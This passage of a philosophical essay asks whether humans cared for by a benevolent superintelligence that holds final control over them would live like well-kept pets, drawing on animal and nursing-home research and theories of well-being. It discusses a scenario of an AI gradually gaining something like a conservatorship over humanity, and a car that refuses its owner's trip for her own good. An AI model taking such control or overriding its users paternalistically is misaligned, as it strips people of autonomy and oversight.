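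Maier and Seligman gave control an exact meaning. An animal can control an outcome if the outcome is more likely, or less likely, when the animal acts than when it does not:

P(outcome | act) ≠ P(outcome | no act)

If an owner lets a dog out just as often when it stays quiet as when it whines, whining gives the dog no control over the door. Maier and Seligman thought that the dogs in the second group had learned that nothing they did made any difference, expected this to continue and stopped trying. They called the result learned helplessness.

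The passivity usually wore off in two or three days, which is surprising if the animals had learned a general lesson about the world. Later work on rats' brains led Maier and Seligman to reverse their theory in 2016. On the new account, passivity and fear are the default response to a long series of shocks, which strongly activates certain brainstem cells that release serotonin. The animal does not have to learn that it is helpless. If it learns that it can stop the shocks, circuits at the front of the brain detect this control and damp down the response.

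Several experiments support the new account. Researchers prevented the passivity by blocking the brainstem cells, and produced it without shocks by activating those cells with drugs. Rats that had learned to stop shocks were also more resilient in later trials they could not control. But most of this work used male rats, and control did not protect them from every effect of the shocks. Rats with control had the same rise in stress hormones as their partners without control, and lost as much of their liking for sugar water.

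Under their original theory, Maier and Seligman expected that an animal would also become passive if food arrived regardless of what it did. A dog that gets dinner at six whether it begs or sleeps would then learn to be helpless. The revised theory gives less reason to expect this, because the passivity starts with prolonged adversity, and a comfortable pet has little of that. Such a pet might still lack the experience of control that would help it cope if its owner died or gave it away. This extrapolates from experiments with electric shocks to domestic life, but owners could reduce the risk by letting a dog solve small problems for itself.

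*Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing* extends the revision, concluding that people, like animals, expect by default to have no control over their surroundings. The experiments on rats do not support so broad a conclusion, since they concern what happens during and after prolonged stress. Adults also enter care after decades of running their own lives, so research in care homes is more relevant to them than research on rats.

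### Choice in nursing homes

The best-known study, reported in Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), began in 1973 at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. Langer and Rodin suspected that some residents were frail partly because they no longer had anything to decide. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them make some choices and gave each a plant to look after. The administrator told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants.

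Three weeks later, residents on the first floor were more alert and active and reported greater well-being. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, their average happiness score rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while the other group's fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The comparison included only 45 people. Because every resident heard one of the two messages, the study cannot show how much the first helped and how much the second harmed.

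The study became famous for its follow-up, which found that eighteen months later, 7 of 47 residents in the group with more responsibility had died, against 13 of 44 in the other group. Langer and Rodin first reported this difference as highly significant, but they had miscalculated and published a correction. According to Green (2014), a psychologist who reworked the figures on a mailing list, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time if the treatment had no effect.

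Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes from the correction that there was no true effect on deaths, but a study of 91 people could easily miss a real benefit. His more serious criticism is that Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments, not individual residents. Any difference between the floors, such as kinder staff, more sunlight or healthier residents at the start, could have affected the results. According to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, the psychologist James Coyne suggests that residents with plants may have done better because looking after the plants changed their daily habits.

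Richard Schulz published a similar experiment in the same year, with 40 residents of a retirement home. Students visited three of his four groups. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, and these residents did better than those whose visitors came at random. But residents who were told in advance when a visitor would come did about as well as those who chose. The benefit may have come from knowing what to expect rather than from having control, and a keeper can make care predictable without giving up any decisions.

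In 1978 Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that after the visits ended, the two groups that had benefited declined, while the others stayed much the same. Losing the students' company cannot fully explain the decline, because the residents with random visits had lost it too. The finding is fragile, with about ten people in each group, but it suggests that people may come to rely on choices that someone else can withdraw, and end up worse off than if they had never had them.

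In a more recent and much larger analysis, *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023) combined 30 reports on 2,668 care-home residents. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to have greater well-being, with a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those who felt more controlled tended to have lower well-being, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.16. A correlation of 0.33 is fairly large for research of this kind, though it means that differences in autonomy account for only about 11% of the differences in well-being.

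Autonomy may improve residents' health, but good health may also give them more autonomy. A healthier resident can do more for herself, and staff may let her decide more because they worry about her less. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials. An intervention designed to support autonomy reduced anxiety in one and increased physical activity in the other. The wider analysis also counted residents as experiencing autonomy if they felt heard and respected, or close to other people. A warm and attentive nurse could improve those feelings without changing who makes the decisions.

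Nursing home residents want control over their lives as well as kind care. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* reviewed 41 studies, and more than half showed that residents thought it essential to do things for themselves and have a say in decisions. They wanted to choose when to get up, what to wear and who shared their room, and to take part in bigger decisions. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* adds control over their money and who visits them. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) describes an American home that changed its routine to let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast. It also cites a study in which adverse health events fell after another home became more like an ordinary house, but that home changed both its building and its routine, so greater choice may not fully explain the improvement.

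### Separating everyday choice from final control

The evidence makes it likely that choice usually improves the lives of animals and people whose other needs are met. The benefit and the right amount of choice depend on the species and the setting. Cats do not seem to want to work for their food, for example, and roaming freely can get a street dog killed.

A keeper could grant every one of these choices and still be able to withdraw them. The rat's wheel stopped the shock only because the experimenter had connected it, and the administrator in Connecticut could have taken the plants back. By Maier and Seligman's definition, a dog controls the door if whining reliably opens it, even though its owner could start ignoring the whining tomorrow. Pettit objects to such power even when it is unused, and none of these experiments varied it.

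A trial in care homes could test the effects of having choices and of having them guaranteed. Researchers might recruit 90 homes and assign them at random to three groups. The first would carry on as before. In the second, residents would decide on meals, bedtimes, visitors, room-mates and some of the home's spending, but managers would tell them plainly that management could change the rules at any time. Residents in the third group would have the same choices, guaranteed by an elected council. The council's decisions would bind the manager, and an outside body would enforce them. Each home in the second group would be paired with one in the third and offer the same choices, similar to the pairing of dogs in the shock experiment.

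Managers in the second group would have to leave the choices in place for the whole trial, so that the researchers could measure the effect of managers having the power to interfere rather than using it. The researchers would track residents' well-being, anxiety, illness and deaths for several years. They would also count how often residents complained about staff or openly disagreed with them, because Sparrow expects people under a master to pander to that master.

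Comparing the first and second groups would show how much everyday choice matters to residents, and comparing the second and third would show how much having the final say matters to them. If residents with guaranteed choices were less anxious or spoke more freely than the second group, a keeper could not provide everything they valued just by being generous. If the second and third groups did equally well, Pettit could still call the second group less free, but it would be harder to claim that people suffer from power that a kind keeper never uses.

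Nobody could run the same trial with dogs, because nobody can tell a dog that its owner has given up the right to lock the door. Residents in all three groups would also still be protected by law, and many would have relatives who could object or move them elsewhere. Even the second group's keeper would be much weaker than a superintelligence.

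## What a well-kept human life would lack

Pets suffer when owners give them up, breed them for looks or leave them alone all day. Suppose a superintelligence did none of this and looked after people generously, reliably and without cruelty, but still had final control over their lives. If such a life lacked something, the cause would have to be the control itself, or living beside something so much more capable.

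### What an adult loses that a dog does not

An owner's six powers would take more from an adult human than they take from a dog, largely because a dog makes no long plans. A woman of thirty may start learning Portuguese this evening because she wants to move to Lisbon in five years. If a keeper controls her movements, she can still make that plan, but the keeper decides whether she moves. Even if the keeper nearly always agrees, she has to guess whether it will agree before she commits years to anything.

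A keeper's control over whom its pet spends time with is serious for both dogs and humans, since a dog can badly miss a particular person or another dog. But humans also choose one another, and they would lose that choice even if a keeper with perfect judgement of character arranged happier marriages than people manage for themselves.

A keeper with power over human reproduction would decide whether people could have children. A neutered dog does not know that it might have had puppies, but an adult can want children for years, decide against them or regret the decision. For many people, raising a child is the longest project of their lives.

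A dog may fight the needle at the vet's, but it has no opinion about the treatment. A patient with cancer can understand what she would have to endure to live another six months and refuse the drugs. A keeper that treated her anyway, even painlessly and successfully, would override a decision that no dog could have made. A keeper that chose when she died would also be deciding for her, even if it chose well, since she may want to finish a book first or die at home.

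A dog that goes to a good new home may grieve for a while and then settle. A person could settle too and still object that nobody asked her. Adults also expect to be able to end relationships themselves, by resigning, divorcing or emigrating.

Owners also make the rules, and kept humans would have no part in making them, even if the rules were excellent. A dog can learn that the sofa is forbidden, and under Donaldson and Kymlicka's idea of dependent agency, someone might notice that the dog likes the sofa and change the rule. An adult human can ask what the rule is for, help write a better one and hold other people to it.

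Another person held several of these powers over the singer Britney Spears from 2008 to 2021, when she was under a conservatorship, in which an American court gives a guardian the right to make an adult's decisions. According to *When Autonomy Breaks*, her father gained control over her money, work and daily schedule, and over whether she could marry and have children, although she continued to tour. In 2021 she told the judge that she wanted her life back. Her case shows that a person with money and success can still feel the loss of control keenly. It is weaker evidence about life under a kind keeper, because she also alleged that she was forced to have a contraceptive device.

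### Pleasure and the experience machine

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three main kinds of theory. Hedonists think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in themselves, not only because people enjoy or want them.

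The hedonist Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depended on how long it lasted and how intense it was. By that measure, a kept human could have the best life anyone has ever had. Her keeper's unused powers would matter only if they made her anxious. A dog is slightly better off in this respect because it cannot worry about what its owner might do next year.

To illustrate a strange result of Bentham's measure, the encyclopedia describes a soul waiting to be born that can have eighty years as a fulfilled human or a much longer life as an oyster that feels only faint pleasure. If pleasures simply add up, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. Some people accept this, but many would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

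John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He thought it better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. His evidence was that "competent judges", people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure, prefer the higher kind.

Nobody has been both Socrates and a pig, however, so a philosopher may be a poor judge of a pig's pleasures. The encyclopedia reports another long-standing objection, that if nobility makes a pleasure better without making it more pleasant, Mill no longer thinks that pleasantness is all that matters. He could reply that nobility does make a pleasure more pleasant, but it is hard to see how.

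Mill wrote that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. This counts against an idle, pampered life, but not necessarily against a kept one, since a generous keeper could fill people's days with Shakespeare, mathematics and good conversation. Even a kept Socrates could be satisfied. But Mill left such comparisons to people who had experienced both sides, and they would be harder to find. The first kept humans would remember life before the keeper, but their grandchildren would have known only kept life.

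Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, gave the best-known argument against hedonism. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would not know she was in the machine. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a mistake, because people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

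Most people agree with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites a study in which 84% of participants were against plugging in, and another, using a shorter version of the story, in which 71% were.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mainly attached to the life they already had. He asked 72 American students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% wanted to leave when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really rich artists in Monaco. Each group had only about two dozen students, so the exact percentages mean little, but if people generally valued reality, more of them should have chosen to leave. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that a preference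 for the status quo and a dislike of risk may explain why people refuse the machine.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* adds that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently, and reports evidence that philosophers are not immune to such biases. These findings weaken Nozick's argument. But if a preference for the status quo makes free people too quick to reject the life of a pet, it would also make people born into that life too quick to accept it.

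Nozick's experience machine is not a direct argument against the kept life, because a kept human's friends, garden and piano are real. She may also know exactly who is in charge, whereas the person in the tank is wrong about nearly everything. The example shows at most that people want more than pleasure, which leaves open whether a kept human could have those other things.

### Satisfied desires

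A desire theorist can object to the machine on the grounds that the person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether desire theories avoid the problem so easily, but they at least make a person's well-being depend on more than her feelings.

On the desire theory of well-being, what a kept human lacks depends on what she wants. If she wants to run her own life, her keeper leaves an important desire unsatisfied, but she may lack nothing if she shares Wozniak's wish to be the family pet. The theory also needs some way to deal with desires that seem bad for the person who has them.

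Derek Parfit imagined someone who could start taking a drug that would make her crave it every morning. The drug gives no pleasure, but going without it hurts, and she will always have a free supply. If well-being is just the total of satisfied desires, she should start taking it. On that view, a keeper could raise everyone's well-being by giving people cravings that it could easily satisfy.

Desire theorists can avoid this by giving more weight to desires about life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He chooses to stay rather than leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what those lives are like, so he might be better off outside. Someone brought up by a kind AI would be in much the same position.

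Perhaps only the desires that a person would have if she knew all the facts should count. According to the encyclopedia, though, a desire theorist must still require her to have the desire. On this theory, making the monk leave would not benefit him if he does not want to leave now, even if he would want to once he knew more. Nor would freeing a kept human benefit her if she does not want freedom now, even if she would value it once she understood it. She would also probably get most of her facts from the keeper.

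### Why contentment would be weak evidence

In an old fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. If justice only meant satisfying wants, the fox would lose nothing by being denied the grapes. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes only because he is sure he cannot have them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him.

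The economist Amartya Sen had the same worry about poor people. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, quotes his remark that someone hungry, ill and homeless may seem happy if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum blames injustice, ignorance and unreflective habit for some preferences of this kind. Her *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) argues that some of people's existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

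A well-kept human is a harder case, because she is neither hungry nor ill. Serene Khader, another philosopher, counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably not have arisen in better ones. A healthy, educated woman's preference for having a keeper meets this definition only if governing oneself is part of basic flourishing, which is the point in dispute. Her preference fits Elster's definition more easily, because that definition depends only on how the preference formed.

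People seem to adapt in this way, though researchers disagree about how often. Robeyns describes a study of Britons born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. She also quotes David Clark, who found only limited support in research on poor countries for the idea that people adapt. Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a reasonable compromise for an adaptive preference, or may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Free people could make both mistakes when judging the lives of kept humans.

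Adapting can also be sensible, as when an ageing runner comes to prefer swimming. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and separates good ones from bad ones by how the person herself judges them. That test works for the runner, but it would fail if a keeper had shaped her judgement along with her preference.

Contentment is evidence of a good life only if people with good lives are more likely to be content than people with bad ones. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

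P(content | good life) ÷ P(content | bad life)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with good lives are content and 30% of people with bad lives are. Learning that someone is content should then triple the odds that her life is good. If people with bad lives adapt until 75% of them are content, it should multiply the odds by only 1.2. If a keeper can make everybody content whatever their lives are like, an observer can't learn anything from people's contentment about whether their lives are good.

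A hedonist can answer that contentment is part of what makes a life good, wherever it comes from. This is consistent, but it means a keeper could greatly improve a person's life by changing only their mood.

### A list of goods

A list of things that are good for people might include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. A kept human could have much of this. She could have close friends, though she might find it hard to be friends with something that controlled her life. She could know more than any scientist alive today. She could learn the violin or climb a mountain, and these would be real achievements even if the keeper could play better and would catch her if she fell.

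A kept human would lack autonomy, and on a simple list theory this would be a loss even if she never minded. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that people need things they do not want. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit a person only if she wants or enjoys them. On that theory, a kept human who cared nothing for autonomy would lose nothing by lacking it, even if her keeper had caused her indifference.

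Two people with the same list could disagree about how much each item matters, and so about whether great knowledge and perfect health make up for lost autonomy. They could also disagree about whether the list applies to dogs. Most philosophers look for one account of well-being that covers every creature, but some think that humans and other animals need different ones. If they do, autonomy may belong on the list for humans but not on the one for dogs.

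Knowing exactly what was good for people would not give a keeper the right to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism.

### Effort that no longer makes a difference

People could lose something important even if no AI had power over them. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Human labour becomes obsolete, and people enter a "post-instrumental" condition in which nothing practical depends on their efforts.

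Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom sees the loss of jobs as the shallower problem, which a culture that valued hobbies, art, nature and conversation could largely solve. The deeper problem is that leisure would lose much of its point too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, or to study if an AI could put knowledge straight into their brains. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* describes a world in which everything "from parenting to pastimes" may be redundant.

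Besides the experience machine, Nozick imagined a "result machine" that could bring about whatever a person wanted to achieve, as Agheli (2020) recounts in *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate*. Nozick thought most people would not want to use it. In Bostrom's world, people would have such machines all around them, and even someone who refused to use them would know they were there.

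One of Bostrom's remedies is artificial purpose, in which an AI designs absorbing challenges for people. A dog playing fetch has this kind of purpose, and it doesn't care that its owner could pick up the ball. A human might care, because she would know that the challenge had been set for her benefit. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions another of his ideas, the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs a particular person to do something. This is more convincing, because a machine with a better voice can't replace the person a friend wants to sing at his wedding.

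The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose effort is redundant could not meet this standard. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough, and adds that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton replies that Bostrom cannot show this exchange is justified because Bostrom does not explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning.

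Bostrom also expects human nature to become entirely malleable, so people could remove their wish to be useful. This might solve the problem, or it might only hide it by making people stop wanting what they can't have.

A keeper would make the loss worse. Free people could decide to keep some work for themselves, such as running their own courts, and accept worse results. Kept humans could do this only if the keeper allowed it, and they might suspect it was quietly correcting their mistakes.

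### Giving up decisions for comfort

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp describes how people could hand control to an AI. In his scenario, a benevolent AI becomes better than people at one kind of decision after another. People let it decide because they are tired, or because deciding for themselves leads to worse results. They lose the skills they no longer practise, and institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones. The AI then holds something like a conservatorship over the human race.

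Krook considers the reply that this would be a good bargain. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He also imagines a car that refuses to take someone to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The refusal partly protects other drivers, which a free society can reasonably require. But to the extent that it protects her from her own choices, the car treats her the way an owner treats a cat kept indoors.

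His evidence that people lose skills is fairly weak. In a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work, those with more confidence in the AI tended to report less critical thinking. But these were self-reports, and putting less thought into a task doesn't mean being unable to do it. Another study linked students' reliance on ChatGPT to procrastination, memory loss and worse academic performance. It also found that students relied on ChatGPT more when they were short of time, and the lack of time could itself explain some of the poor results.

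Krook also argues that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His answer is a good reason to distrust a keeper's reports about its humans' happiness. It does not show that no kept human could be happy, but Krook's case does not depend on that, because a happy person can still lack autonomy.

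Krook's most persuasive warning is that giving up decisions can be hard to undo. Someone who had let an AI choose her work, friends and home for thirty years might still have the legal right to make those decisions herself but have little idea how.

### One life with four added rights

Imagine Ruth, a forty-year-old woman with perfect health, good friends and every comfort. Her keeper has all six of an owner's powers and can also change what she wants, though it has never treated her badly. Suppose she then gains four rights, one at a time, that the keeper cannot take back.

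*A right to leave.* Ruth can move somewhere the keeper does not control and take enough with her to live on. If she stays, she is more like a long-term guest than a pet. Someone who thinks consent is what matters could say that her life no longer resembles a pet's. But she needs somewhere to go and the skills to live there. If the keeper runs the whole planet, the right is worth little, because she can only move to another place it controls.

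If humans had a right to contest decisions, an independent court could make the keeper reverse them. Pettit and Sparrow would probably say that this right, more than the right to leave, frees humans from the keeper's power, because a guest who has to abandon her friends to escape a bad rule is still largely in her host's power. A dog can't bring a complaint unless a human does it on the dog's behalf.

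*Control over having children.* Ruth could already appeal if her keeper refused to let her have a child, but now she doesn't need permission. On a list that includes autonomy and family life, this is a large gain even if she decides against children. It also affects kept humans as a group, because their keepers no longer decide whether there will be more of them and what they will look like, as breeders and owners do with pugs. Someone who objects to pet keeping mainly because people create animals to suit themselves would say that Ruth's life stops resembling a pet's at this step.

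*Protection from altered desires.* Without this protection, the keeper could respect Ruth's other rights and simply make her never want to use them. A desire theorist should therefore wait until this last step to judge how well her life is going, because only then are her satisfied desires reliably her own. The protection would be hard to define, since friends and books also change what people want. It might cover any influence that Ruth would reject if she understood how it worked. Because the other rights depend on it so heavily, a careful person would ask for it first.

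Bentham would value each of the four rights only if it made Ruth feel better, and he would not object to her life just because it resembled a pet's. An objective list theorist would say that her life improved gradually and that no single step stopped it from being a pet's life. Even with all four rights, Ruth would still have the problem Bostrom describes, because the world would do just as well without her work.

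### People who already live under powers they cannot check

Many people live well under powers they cannot control. Small children do, and many religious believers find comfort in a God whom nobody can overrule. Hardly any citizen can change a law alone, and some people have happy marriages and satisfying work under dictators. It would be insulting to tell these people that their lives are not worth living. Their example counts strongly against Krook's claim that no reward can make up for lost autonomy.

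Children are the most familiar example of people living under others' care and control, but they grow up. A childhood that lasted until death would be a sad life for most people, even if every day were pleasant. Some adults with severe intellectual disabilities do need care all their lives and can live very well, so permanent dependence cannot be the whole problem. But their carers answer to courts and inspectors, and relatives or advocates can speak for them. Without such checks, a carer's kindness would not be enough to reassure society.

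Believers are different because their experience does not depend on whether God exists. If there is no God, they live well while believing in an unchecked power without being under one. Their lives show that believing in such a power need not make people anxious or servile, which is a useful correction to Sparrow. But most believers do not expect God to decide where they live or whom they marry, and in many countries they can leave their religion.

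Citizens under a dictator come closest to kept humans, since the power over them is real and may last all their lives. Some live well, partly because the dictator knows little about them and has other things to do. He also depends on other people to enforce his orders, and young citizens have a fair chance of outliving him. A superintelligence could pay attention to everyone at once, and it need not grow old.
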